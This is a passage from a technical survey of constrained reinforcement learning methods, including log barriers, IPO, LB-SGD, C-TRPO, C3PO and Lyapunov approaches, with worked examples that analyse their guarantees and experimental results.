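In the table, the lost reward is always just under $1/t$. With $m$ limits, it is at most $m/t$ if the reward is concave and the costs are convex, and the table's last column is a clue to the proof. At the barrier's maximum $x_t$, the gradient of the reward equals the sum of the cost gradients, each weighted by $\lambda_i = 1/(t z_i)$, so $x_t$ is a stationary point of the Lagrangian with these multipliers. Under these conditions, a stationary point is a maximum, so no feasible point can have a reward above $f(x_t) + \sum_i \lambda_i z_i$. Each product $\lambda_i z_i$ is $1/t$, so the sum is $m/t$. With one limit and $t = 20$, the lost reward is at most 0.05.

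The proof applies to finite CMDPs because they can be written as linear programs, which are convex, over the discounted share of time spent on each state-action pair. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) applies a log barrier to the linear program of an ordinary Markov decision problem, which has no separate cost. The barrier makes the objective strictly convex, and its solution approaches that of the linear program as the barrier's weight falls.

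Neural policies lack this structure because their returns are neither concave nor convex in the network's parameters, so gradient ascent may stop at a stationary point far below the maximum. For example, with a reward of $x^2$, $x$ at least 0, the cost $x$ again limited to 1, and $t = 20$, gradient ascent from $x = 0.02$ moves away from the limit and ends at $x = 0$. This loses 1 unit of reward, 20 times the supposed bound. Milosevic and colleagues still treat the central path as a useful guide for networks, because a policy that follows it approaches the limit gradually.

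### Interior-point Policy Optimization

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought the barrier to deep reinforcement learning. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) adds it to PPO's clipped objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^m \log\big(d_i - J_{C_i}(\pi_\theta)\big).$$

The gradient of the barrier is the cost gradient divided by $-tz$. IPO therefore behaves like a Lagrangian method whose multiplier is $1/(tz)$. This multiplier depends only on the current slack $z$, so it adds no lag of its own.

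The IPO paper states the $m/t$ bound for this objective, but its proof assumes that a stationary point of the Lagrangian is a maximum, which is not generally true for a neural network. The bound also applies to PPO's surrogate, not the true return. The surrogate is a per-step average, so a gap of 0.05 corresponds to about 5 units of discounted total reward at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The experiments compared IPO with CPO and with a primal-dual method that used the same clipped objective. The tasks were Gather (cost limit 0.1) and Circle (limit 5), both with a point mass, and a running robot with restricted speed (limit 50). Averaged over ten runs, IPO reached a higher reward and a lower cost than CPO in all three tasks, though CPO converged faster. After a grid search over its hyperparameters, the primal-dual method matched IPO's final policy in Gather, but it varied more during training and did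 worst in Circle. When Gather had two kinds of object to avoid, IPO met both limits in each of three settings.

Liu and colleagues also raised the Gather limit from 0.1 to 1 bomb per episode. An untrained policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode. Training with CPO raised this to about 1, while training with IPO lowered it to about 0.25, and both methods earned nearly as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts. Unlike CPO, a barrier favours a wider margin even when the policy is already some way below the limit. However, IPO builds on PPO and CPO on TRPO, so the barrier may not explain the whole difference.

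The untrained policy's cost of 0.8 also suggests that training with the original limit of 0.1 began from an infeasible policy. When the slack $z$ is negative, its logarithm is undefined and the multiplier $1/(tz)$ is negative, which would reward cost. IPO's published algorithm has no rule for this case.

The single setting $t$ is easier to tune than a starting multiplier and a learning rate. Reward and cost both rise with $t$, so Liu and colleagues recommend a binary search, starting from the largest discounted reward. But each trial is a training run, and a run with too large a $t$ may produce unsafe policies.

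### Why a barrier alone is not enough

A gradient step can cross the limit even though the barrier is infinite there. In the two-parameter example with a slack of 0.2 and $t = 20$, the barrier subtracts $1/(20\times0.2) = 0.25$ from the first component of the reward gradient, which changes the gradient from $(3, 4)$ to $(2.75, 4)$. A step of length 1 in this direction goes to $(0.57, 0.82)$, which adds 0.57 of cost and overshoots the limit by 0.37. TRPO's step, with no barrier, overshoots by 0.4.

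The barrier's gradient equals the reward gradient in magnitude only at a slack of 0.017, and a step of length 1 passes over that region. Maximising the barrier objective exactly inside the trust region would give $(0.18, 0.98)$, which keeps a slack of 0.022 and gains 4.47 units of reward, 0.05 less than CPO. The violation occurs because the step follows the gradient at the starting point too far. To stay feasible, a gradient-based algorithm has to shorten its steps as the slack shrinks.

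### LB-SGD

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a suitable step size from the slack. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, follows noisy estimates of the barrier objective's gradient, $v$. Let $b$ be the rate at which the cost changes along $v$, and let $M$ be a known smoothness constant: the gradients of the reward and the cost change by at most $M$ times the distance moved. With one limit, the length of the step is

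$$\min\left(\frac{z}{2|b| + \sqrt{Mz}},\;\; \frac{\|v\|}{\hat M}\right), \qquad \hat M = M + \frac{10M}{tz} + \frac{8b^2}{tz^2}.$$

The expression with $z$ in the numerator prevents a step from using more than half the slack. A step of length $\ell$ raises the cost by at most $|b|\ell + M\ell^2/2$, and this limit on $\ell$ keeps that bound at or below $z/2$. $\hat M$ bounds the local curvature of the barrier objective, and the expression containing it keeps the step short enough to improve that objective.

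The next table shows the rule applied to the two-parameter example, where the functions are linear, $M = 0$, the noise is zero, and $t = 20$.

| Slack before | Barrier's pull | Step length | Slack after | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.28 |
| 0.025 | 2 | 0.052 | 0.0125 | 0.24 |

At a slack of 0.0125, the barrier's pull is 4, which exceeds the reward gradient, so the next step lowers the cost. The four steps together gain 1.86 units of reward, less than half the 4.52 that CPO predicts for a single update.

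With noisy data, LB-SGD replaces $z$ in the step-size rule with its lower confidence bound and $|b|$ with its upper confidence bound. Over $T$ updates with $m$ limits, it sets each bound's failure probability to $\hat\delta/(mT)$, so that every policy in the run is feasible with probability at least $1-\hat\delta$. For a 95% guarantee over 1,000 updates with one limit, each bound's failure probability is 0.005%.

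This guarantee requires a starting point with known positive slack, known smoothness constants, and noise of known size whose large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. For convergence, Usmanova and colleagues also assume that the permitted set is bounded and that the functions change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Wherever some slacks are small, there must also be a direction that increases all of them at a rate of at least $l$. This condition is an extended form of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification. Without such a direction, LB-SGD could stall at the limit, because the permitted step approaches zero as the slack does.

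Given such a direction and enough data per update, the slack never falls below $c/t$, where

$$c = \frac12\left(\frac{l}{4L(2m+1)}\right)^m.$$

In the best case, $l = L$, the constant $c$ is 0.042 for one limit and 0.00002 for three. With several limits, the floor is therefore extremely low, and the algorithm needs very accurate estimates to operate close to it.

The barrier's gradient divides by an estimated slack, so the same estimation error changes the multiplier more when the slack is small. If $t = 20$ and the estimate may be off by 0.01 in either direction, the multiplier is between 0.24 and 0.26 at a true slack of 0.2. When the true slack is 0.02, the correct multiplier is 2.5, but the estimated one can be anywhere from 1.7 to 5. The ratio of two noisy estimates is also biased and prone to extreme values, even if each estimate is well behaved.

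LB-SGD needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ measurements ($\varepsilon^{-3}$ updates with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ measurements each) to reduce the error in the optimality conditions to $\varepsilon$ on a non-convex problem. For convex problems, the total is $\varepsilon^{-6}$, up to logarithmic factors. Usmanova and colleagues compare the non-convex figure with a known lower bound of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for problems without safety requirements. Halving the error multiplies the measurements by 128 with LB-SGD and by 16 under the lower bound. Nobody has shown whether safe learning requires this many measurements.

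LB-SGD can work well in practice even when its assumptions may not hold. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, combined it with a learned model of the environment to make an algorithm called CERL. CERL learned three Safety Gym tasks from camera images, with the usual limit of 25. It was the only method tested that stayed within the limit throughout training, while CPO and a model-based Lagrangian method took about 1.5 million steps to come within it. The Lagrangian method ended slightly ahead on one task. CERL also evaluates each policy under several plausible models and uses the highest predicted cost, so the barrier is only partly responsible for these results. As and colleagues acknowledge that LB-SGD's conditions are hard to meet in realistic settings, so the evidence for CERL's safety is experimental.

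### Guarantees for policy gradients

The general theory of LB-SGD guarantees only a stationary point on non-convex problems. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) prove a stronger result for CMDPs: with high probability, every policy in the run is feasible and the last one is close to optimal. The algorithm estimates costs and gradients from trajectories of the current policy, cut off at a fixed length, and doesn't need a simulator that can start from arbitrary states.

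The analysis still assumes a feasible start and an escape direction, and adds three conditions on the policy class. The first and second derivatives of $\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ must be bounded, which gives the smoothness constant. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix must stay above some $\mu_F > 0$. The policy class must be able to represent the advantages with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ under the optimal policy's distribution of states and actions.

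These conditions limit how far the reward of any stationary point of the barrier objective can fall below the optimum. If $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}} = 0$, the gap is at most $m/t$. This is the same as the central-path bound, but it doesn't require the returns to be concave or convex in the parameters.

Reaching an error of about $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute a factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to safe exploration, because a primal-dual method needs only $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples but guarantees zero violation only on average over the iterates. The number of trajectories needed to estimate the barrier gradient accurately grows as $z^{-4}$, where $z$ is the slack, so halving the slack requires 16 times as many.

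With one constraint, the sample bound also contains $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, which is $10^{44}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The error from an imperfect policy class, $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}$, is multiplied by at least $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$, or a million at the same $\gamma$. Softmax policies violate the Fisher condition as they become deterministic, so the theorem covers them only if their parameters stay bounded.

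The step sizes are also tiny. The smoothness constant is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. It equals 20,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and both derivative bounds are 1. Using this value in the step-size rule shortens the first step in the table from 0.18 to about 0.00007.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD in a small grid world. A primal-dual method and IPO with a fixed step size also explored safely, but only after manual tuning, while LB-SGD computed its step sizes from samples. As the theory predicts, LB-SGD needed more samples per iteration near the constraint limit.

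### Learning from preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the outputs of a system such as a language model, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. Rewards and costs are never observed directly. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends LB-SGD to this setting with ZO-LBPG, which works without a learned reward model. Each limit is a minimum level of harmlessness, and the slack is the margin above it.

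To estimate a gradient, ZO-LBPG shifts the policy's parameters a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction, generates one output from the original policy and one from the shifted policy, and asks several people which is better. A statistical model of human choice converts the share of votes into a difference in return. ZO-LBPG multiplies this difference by the direction and by $d/\mu$, where $d$ here is the number of parameters, and averages the results over many directions.

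Both outputs in a pair use the same random seed, so they are identical until the two policies first choose different actions. This greatly reduces the noise that the factor $d/\mu$ amplifies. To estimate the slack, people judge single outputs as acceptable or not. The algorithm uses a lower confidence bound on the slack in the barrier, which pushes the policy away from the constraint boundary more strongly when the estimate is uncertain.

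People also see the outputs of the shifted policies, so these policies have to be safe too. The shift $\mu$ is small enough that, with high probability, each shifted policy keeps at least half of the guaranteed minimum slack. Chen and colleagues prove this under assumptions close to those of Ni and Kamgarpour, plus a known model of how people choose. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs $\varepsilon^{-6} + d^3\varepsilon^{-5}$ trajectories and $\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$ human judgements.

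Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading terms do not depend on $d$, the number of parameters. However, if constants are ignored, the $\varepsilon^{-8}$ term exceeds the term that depends on $d$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below $d^{-5}$. Even with 8 parameters, that is an error below 0.00003, so at ordinary accuracy the term that depends on $d$ is larger.

The experiments compare ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method that uses the same kind of feedback. In a synthetic problem with six states and three limits, ZO-LBPG had no violations in ten runs, while about two-thirds of the primal-dual method's policies were infeasible. In the other experiment, both methods trained an 8-parameter adapter on a frozen 3-billion-parameter language model. ZO-LBPG stayed feasible in all three runs by its own estimates and raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The primal-dual method reached 2.94,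 but 43.5% of its policies were infeasible. Its feasible policies alone averaged 2.86, so ZO-LBPG's conservatism reduced helpfulness.

All the judgements were simulated. A full run of 300 iterations uses about 157 million judgements at the stated batch sizes, with 256 simulated evaluators per question. The experiment supports the safety claim but does not show whether the method is practical with human evaluators.

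### Bias and adaptive weights

With a fixed barrier, the policy never reaches the limit. If the true multiplier is $\nu$, the final slack is roughly $1/(t\nu)$, which is 0.025 for $\nu = 2$ and 0.5 for $\nu = 0.1$ at $t = 20$. As with the softplus penalty, the slack depends on the unknown multiplier. Exact penalties avoid this bias, and so does C-TRPO, which puts the barrier inside the trust region.

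Raising $t$ reduces the bias but makes training harder. *CSPO* attributes this to steeper gradients near the boundary. With a larger $t$, the policy settles closer to the limit, where the barrier's gradient changes faster, even though the gradient at any given slack is smaller. The barrier's curvature at the balancing point is $t\nu^2$, which in the two-parameter example is 180 at $t = 20$ and 900 at $t = 100$. Plain gradient ascent becomes unstable once its step size exceeds two divided by this curvature, so the largest stable step size falls from 0.011 to 0.002.

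Classical interior-point methods deal with this by raising $t$ gradually, and *CLARA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) does the same for IPO. Its adaptive version first ignores the reward and lowers one cost at a time until the policy is feasible, using barriers to maintain the limits already met. It then trains with a small $t$ and multiplies it by a constant factor each time the policy converges. In a simulated mobile network that divides bandwidth between three kinds of users, the adaptive version met the limits that the original IPO exceeded. The first phase removes the need for a feasible starting policy, but it allows violations until it ends.

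### Relaxed barriers

Another way to handle infeasible policies is to change the barrier's shape. *Second-Order Stein Variational Dynamic Optimization* (2024), which plans robot trajectories, uses a relaxed barrier because an ordinary one cannot accept an infeasible trajectory. When the slack is below a threshold $\kappa$, a quadratic replaces the logarithm, with the same value and slope at the threshold. The pull is then

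$$\frac{2\kappa - z}{t\kappa^2} \quad\text{for } z < \kappa,$$

which is finite at the limit and keeps growing beyond it. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021) uses relaxed barriers in reinforcement learning for vehicles, where they keep the gradients bounded.

A finite pull can be too weak to keep the policy within the limit. In the two-parameter example, with $t = 20$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, the pull at the limit is 2, while the reward gradient is 3. The two balance at a slack of −0.05, so the policy settles outside the limit. To prevent this, $\kappa$ must be at most $2/(t\nu)$, or 0.033 here, so choosing $\kappa$ again requires knowing the multiplier $\nu$.

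*Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (2019) combines several constraints into one by taking the largest. This creates corners where no gradient exists, so the method smooths the combined function before applying the logarithm. The barrier itself still becomes infinite at the smoothed limit, so the method needs a feasible start and shrinking steps, as LB-SGD does.

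## Building the barrier into the trust region

A log-barrier penalty keeps the policy some distance inside the cost limit, so it never quite reaches the best feasible policy. C-TRPO (Milosevic et al., 2025) leaves the objective unchanged and adds the barrier to the distance that defines the trust region. Near the limit, even a small increase in cost produces a large distance, and every policy beyond the limit is infinitely far away. If the distance is computed exactly, a trust region of any finite radius therefore contains only feasible policies.

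### Distances from convex functions

Any smooth convex function $\Phi$ defines a kind of distance. Draw the tangent to $\Phi$ at a point $y$ and follow it to another point $x$. The function curves upwards, so it lies above the tangent there, and the gap is the Bregman divergence:

$$D_\Phi(x\,\|\,y) = \Phi(x) - \Phi(y) - \nabla\Phi(y)^\top(x-y).$$

For $\Phi(x) = x^2$, the gap is $(x-y)^2$. For probabilities, if $\Phi$ is the sum of $x\log x$ over all outcomes, the gap is the KL divergence. The gap grows fastest where $\Phi$ curves most sharply, and swapping $x$ and $y$ usually changes it.

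TRPO's average KL divergence is also a Bregman divergence. It comes from a convex function of the shares of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. The slack is linear in those shares, so any convex function $\phi$ of the slack is convex in them too, and adding it to TRPO's function gives another valid divergence. C-TRPO uses a $\phi$ whose slope falls to minus infinity as the slack approaches zero, such as $-\log x$ or $x\log x$. If the current policy $\pi_k$ has slack $z$ and a candidate $\pi$ has slack $z'$, the new divergence is

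$$D_C(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi) = \bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi) + \beta\,\big[\phi(z) - \phi(z') - \phi'(z')(z - z')\big],$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the barrier. With $\phi = -\log$ and a current slack of 0.2, the bracket is 0.31 for a candidate with a slack of 0.1 and 6.7 for one with a slack of 0.02. It has no upper bound as $z'$ approaches zero.

### The update in practice

The agent has not run the candidate, so it doesn't know $z'$. Milosevic and colleagues therefore use the surrogate cost again. Let $y$ be the predicted change in cost. The barrier term becomes

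$$\Psi(y) = \phi(z-y) - \phi(z) + \phi'(z)\,y,$$

and C-TRPO maximises the surrogate reward subject to $\bar D_{KL} + \beta\Psi(y) \le \delta$.

This formula uses a prediction and also swaps the old and new policies. The swap matters for $\phi(x) = x\log x$, the function used in all the main experiments. At $y = z$, where the candidate is predicted to be exactly at the limit, $\Psi$ equals $z$. In the two-parameter example with a slack of 0.2 and $\beta = 1$, the barrier adds only 0.2 to such a policy's distance, compared with a radius of 0.5. The surrogate therefore stays finite as the candidate approaches the limit, whereas with $-\log x$ it still grows to infinity. C-TRPO defines $\Psi$ as infinite beyond the limit, and the line search has to enforce that rule.

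To compute a step, C-TRPO replaces the divergence by its quadratic approximation, as TRPO does. Both $\Psi$ and its slope are zero at $y = 0$, so only the curvature, $\phi''(z)$, contributes. Since $y \approx a^\top\Delta\theta$, the trust region becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top\big(H + \beta\,\phi''(z)\,aa^\top\big)\Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

The step is TRPO's formula with this matrix in place of $H$. The added term increases the measured length only of moves that change the cost. Multiplying a vector by $aa^\top$ takes one dot product, so the conjugate gradient method works as before. Each update needs one solve, while CPO needs two.

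In the two-parameter example with $\phi(x) = x\log x$ and $\beta = 1$, the curvature at a slack of 0.2 is 5, and the matrix is diagonal with entries 6 and 1. The step is $(0.12, 0.96)$, which uses 0.12 of the 0.2 slack and gains 4.18 units of reward. With $\phi = -\log$, the curvature is 25, and the step uses 0.03 of the slack and gains 4.04. The table lists the slack used, followed by the reward gain, for several starting points.

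| Slack before the step | CPO | C-TRPO, $x\log x$ | C-TRPO, $-\log x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.60 / 5.00 | 0.43 / 4.69 | 0.50 / 4.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 / 5.00 | 0.26 / 4.40 | 0.19 / 4.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 / 4.52 | 0.12 / 4.18 | 0.03 / 4.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 / 4.14 | 0.04 / 4.05 | 0.002 / 4.00 |

C-TRPO begins to turn much earlier than CPO and never plans to use all the slack. (These are steps before the line search. When the cost rises, $\Psi$ grows faster than its quadratic approximation. The true divergence of the step $(0.12, 0.96)$ is 0.51, so a strict line search would shorten it slightly.)

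The step also has the form $H^{-1}(g - \nu a)$, up to its length, with the multiplier

$$\nu = \frac{r}{s + 1/(\beta\phi''(z))}.$$

In the example, C-TRPO's multiplier $\nu$ is 1.0 at a slack of 2, 2.5 at a slack of 0.2, and approaches 3 as the slack vanishes. The step would leave the predicted cost unchanged at $\nu = r/s = 3$, but $\nu$ never reaches that value. Each step therefore raises the predicted cost a little as long as reward and cost rise together. A log-barrier penalty pushes the policy back if it gets too close to the limit, but a barrier built into the trust-region distance only slows the policy's approach.

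The barrier slows movement away from the constraint boundary as much as movement toward it. If the reward gradient in the example were $(-3, 4)$, TRPO would lower the cost by 0.6, while C-TRPO would lower it by only 0.12.

### Choosing β

Milosevic and colleagues prove that C-TRPO approaches CPO as $\beta$ falls to zero, because the barrier gets thinner until the trust region fills all of CPO's. The proof concerns the surrogate divergence, however, and with the quadratic approximation a very small $\beta$ is a poor way to imitate CPO. As $\beta$ vanishes, the matrix returns to $H$ and the computed step returns to TRPO's, $(0.6, 0.8)$, which crosses the limit. A line search that repeatedly multiplies the step by 0.8 would need five reductions, leaving a gain of 1.64, compared with 4.52 for CPO.

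On the ant running task, values of $\beta$ up to 1 did not reduce the final reward, but larger values did. Milosevic and colleagues attribute the drop partly to noise in the barrier term and recommend $\beta = 1$. That recommendation depends on the units of cost when $\phi(x) = x\log x$. Dividing the cost and the limit by 100 also shrinks the added matrix by a factor of 100, so $\beta$ has to rise to compensate. With $\phi(x) = -\log x$, the same rescaling leaves the matrix unchanged.

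### Guarantees in continuous time

The theory covers C-NPG, the natural-gradient version of the method, in the limit of infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \big(H + \beta\,\phi''(z)\,aa^\top\big)^{-1} g.$$

Milosevic and colleagues prove that a policy that starts strictly inside the limits stays feasible, and that its reward converges to that of the best feasible policy. If several policies tie for best, it converges to the one closest to its starting point in the new divergence. No other optimal policy is exactly at fewer of the limits.

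The example shows why the barrier keeps the policy safe without moving the optimum. With $\phi = -\log$ and $\beta = 1$, the slack $z$ close to the limit shrinks at a rate of about $3z^2$, so after time $t$ it is about $1/(3t)$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. A log-barrier penalty of weight $1/t$ gives the same slack, because the true multiplier at the limit is 3. Training therefore follows the central path, and the effective barrier weight falls over time without a hand-chosen schedule.

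These theorems assume a finite problem, exact gradients and policies that visit every state. The parameters must also be able to represent every policy and to move each one in every direction. A table with a separate parameter for each state-action pair meets both conditions, but a neural network for a robot with continuous states generally does not.

Finite steps weaken the result even in the linear example. Close to the limit, the computed step with $x\log x$ uses a fraction $0.75/\beta$ of the remaining slack. At $\beta = 1$, a quarter of the slack is left, but at $\beta = 0.5$ the step would cross the limit, and only the line search could prevent this. With $-\log x$, the fraction shrinks as the slack shrinks.

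Sampling noise is a bigger problem. In the earlier CPO example, the slack is 0.2 and errors in the predicted cost have a standard deviation of 0.3. CPO uses all the slack and breaks the limit half the time. C-TRPO with $x\log x$ leaves a slack of 0.08 and breaks the limit about 39% of the time. With $-\log x$, it leaves 0.17 and breaks the limit about 28% of the time.

For the practical algorithm, Milosevic and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound as CPO's, but with $\delta$ replaced by $\delta - \beta\Psi$, the part of the radius that the barrier has not used. In the example, this lowers the permitted error by about 4%. Their further conclusion that the bound rules out any increase in cost for very large $\beta$ does not follow, because they hold $\Psi$ fixed while $\beta$ grows. In the example, a very large $\beta$ gives the step $(0, 1)$, where the KL divergence is the full 0.5 and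 $\beta\Psi$ is zero, so the bound is the same as CPO's.

### Delayed return after a violation

The barrier is undefined once the policy has crossed the limit, so C-TRPO takes the same recovery steps as CPO. CPO returns to reward steps as soon as it can reach the limit, but C-TRPO waits until the cost has fallen to a set fraction of the limit, 80% in the experiments. With a limit of 25, if a policy's cost reaches 26, C-TRPO lowers it to 20 before returning to reward steps. The full limit then applies again until the next violation. This two-threshold rule is a form of hysteresis, which many thermostats use to avoid switching on and off constantly.

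Without the delay, C-TRPO can get stuck at the limit when it starts from an infeasible policy. The matrix may explain why. With $x\log x$, the barrier resists a change in cost fifty times as strongly at a cost of 24.9, where the slack is 0.1, as at 20. Estimates of the divergence also tend to be more reliable further inside the limit.

CPO could use the same delay rule, so Milosevic and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without it on eight tasks, with five seeds each. The delay made both safer and slightly lowered C-TRPO's reward. C-TRPO without the delay still had a lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the barrier accounts for part of the improvement. In another test, they added noise to C-TRPO's cost estimates on the ant task. More noise raised the cost regret but lowered the final reward only slightly.

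C-TRPO also beat CPO on cost regret in a wider comparison with nine methods, but it did less well in an independent test. *CSPO* tested C-TRPO on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, and C-TRPO finished under the limit in six. In the other three, its average costs were 34.8, 28.3 and 28.9, while CPO's were slightly lower at 33.3, 27.4 and 25.0.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) raise the same objection to C-TRPO as to CPO's recovery steps. Neither of C-TRPO's additions helps when the limit is zero, because the barrier has no slack to act on and 80% of the limit is also zero.

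Milosevic and colleagues also acknowledge that the divergence is hard to estimate and that they did not analyse how it behaves with finite samples. A limit on average cost handles requirements on individual states poorly. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) address such requirements in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by cutting the agent's credit for present and future reward whenever it breaks a local limit, instead of adding up costs.

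### C3PO: a penalty that recedes

Like TRPO, C-TRPO needs a lot of computation and data. In a follow-up paper, Milosevic and colleagues introduce Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO), which uses a PPO loss to imitate C-TRPO's path.

They first split the trust region into two conditions, one on the KL divergence and one on the barrier. With $\phi = -\log$, the barrier term is

$$\Psi(y) = -\log\Big(1 - \frac{y}{z}\Big) - \frac{y}{z},$$

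which depends only on the ratio $y/z$. For steps that raise the cost, a cap on $\Psi$ is therefore the same as a cap on the fraction of the slack that one update may use. Call that fraction $w$. A cap of 0.0013 on $\Psi$, for example, corresponds to $w = 0.05$.

C3PO enforces the cap $y \le wz$ with the same kind of exact penalty as P3O, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A_R,\, \bar\rho A_R)\big] - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\; \hat y - \min(z, wz)\big),$$

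where $\hat y$ is the clipped estimate of the change in cost. If the policy is feasible, the penalty starts once an update has used a fraction $w$ of the slack. If it is infeasible, $\min(z, wz)$ equals $z$ and the penalty is P3O's, so C3PO needs no separate recovery phase. Setting $w = 1$ gives P3O everywhere.

With $w = 0.05$ and exact predictions, each update leaves at least 95% of the current slack, so a policy with a slack of 25 needs at least 45 updates to reduce it to 2.5. The penalty's starting point moves towards the limit along with the policy, so no fixed margin remains at the end. The cap applies only to increases in cost, so unlike C-TRPO, it does not resist moves away from the limit.

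The cap is strict even far from the limit. In the two-parameter example with a slack of 2, C3PO may use 0.1 and gains 4.28, while C-TRPO with $-\log x$ uses 0.5 and gains 4.82. The permitted increase is only 0.05 at a slack of 1, and closer to the limit it soon becomes smaller than any realistic sampling error.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that the penalised update has the same solutions as the update with the barrier condition, for a suitable $w$ and a large enough $\kappa$. The proof covers only steps that do not lower the cost, and it assumes the policy can take any form. It applies to single updates, so the claim that the whole training run stays near the central path rests on the analogy with C-TRPO and on experiments.

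C3PO was trained with $\kappa = 30$ and $w = 0.05$ on four running and four navigation tasks, for 10 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the final average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 / 15.0 | 3,019 / 13.2 | 3,106 / 25.1 | 3,122 / 21.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 / 13.3 | 2,841 / 12.1 | 2,824 / 23.1 | 3,020 / 27.0 |
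| Humanoid | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,746 / 12.2 | 5,569 / 16.2 | 5,492 / 4.2 |
| Hopper | 1,674 / 9.9 | 1,621 / 17.7 | 1,696 / 25.7 | 1,633 / 14.6 |
| Car Button | 2.3 / 53.4 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 1.1 / 33.5 | 0.2 / 40.9 |
| Point Goal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 20.4 / 28.2 | 5.7 / 17.1 |
| Racecar Circle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 29.5 / 20.2 | 29.8 / 23.1 | 0.9 / 13.1 |
| Point Push | 4.5 / 20.2 | 1.0 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 28.9 | 0.7 / 14.1 |

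C3PO, C-TRPO and P3O each met the limit in six of the eight tasks, while CPO met it in three. Two of CPO's misses were by less than 1. C3PO's cost was more than twice the limit in Car Button and about 50% over it in Point Goal. At those costs its loss is the same as P3O's with a weight of 30, so the receding penalty can't help. In Hopper and Point Push, C3PO earned the most reward of any method in the study that met the limit.

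The paper describes C3PO as consistently better than earlier PPO penalty methods, but the results on individual tasks are more mixed. P3O earned more reward than C3PO with three of the four running robots, although it exceeded the cost limit with one of them. Among the tasks where both methods met the limit, C3PO's clearest advantage was in Racecar Circle, where P3O hardly learned the task. C3PO also left much of the allowed cost unused there and earned less than CPO and C-TRPO, as one would expect if the cap on each update were too strict.

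Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that they tested C3PO only in small simulations with one cost per task. They leave larger problems and theoretical guarantees to future work.

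## Lyapunov functions: from one overall limit to a condition at each state

CPO, C-TRPO and the penalty methods predict a new policy's cost by averaging over states that the old policy visited, so the prediction can be wrong if the new policy visits different states. Lyapunov functions can provide a condition that holds at every state, which would not have this weakness.

In control theory, a Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, and this number falls as the system runs. Kinetic energy is a Lyapunov function for a ball rolling on a rough floor, because friction reduces it until the ball stops. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to learning agents by allowing only actions that lower a hand-designed function.

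One of their tasks was to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The Lyapunov function was the energy the pendulum still lacked. An agent restricted to actions that reduced this shortfall reached the upright position in every trial. Its first ten test trials took 25.4 seconds on average, compared with 584 seconds for an agent without the restriction. By the end of training, however, the restricted agent was slower, at 21.0 seconds against 18.7. The pendulum can be swung up faster by braking it at times to turn it around sooner, but the restriction ruled out braking because it lowers the pendulum's energy.

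### The condition and its proof

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) compute the Lyapunov function from the cost instead of designing it by hand. They start from a feasible baseline policy $\pi_B$. Costs are undiscounted, and every policy ends the episode within $T$ steps.

A Lyapunov function $L$ is never negative, equals zero once the episode has ended, and satisfies

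$$L(s_0) \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_B}\big[c(s,a) + L(s')\big] \le L(s) \;\text{ at every state } s,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s'$ the next state. $L(s)$ is a budget for the rest of the episode. It must cover the immediate cost and, on average, the budget of the next state.

Any policy $\pi$ that meets the second condition in place of $\pi_B$ is feasible. Along an episode of $\pi$, the expected cost at step $t$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[L(s_t)] - \mathbb{E}[L(s_{t+1})]$. Adding up these differences cancels every term except the first and the last, and the last is zero. Therefore

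$$J_C(\pi) \le L(s_0) \le d.$$

The proof needs no surrogate and no trust region, and $\pi$ need not resemble the baseline.

### Building the function

The simplest choice for $L$ is the baseline's own expected remaining cost. However, this forbids any change that raises the expected remaining cost at any state, even if the baseline is far below the limit. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance $\varepsilon(s) \ge 0$ for each step:

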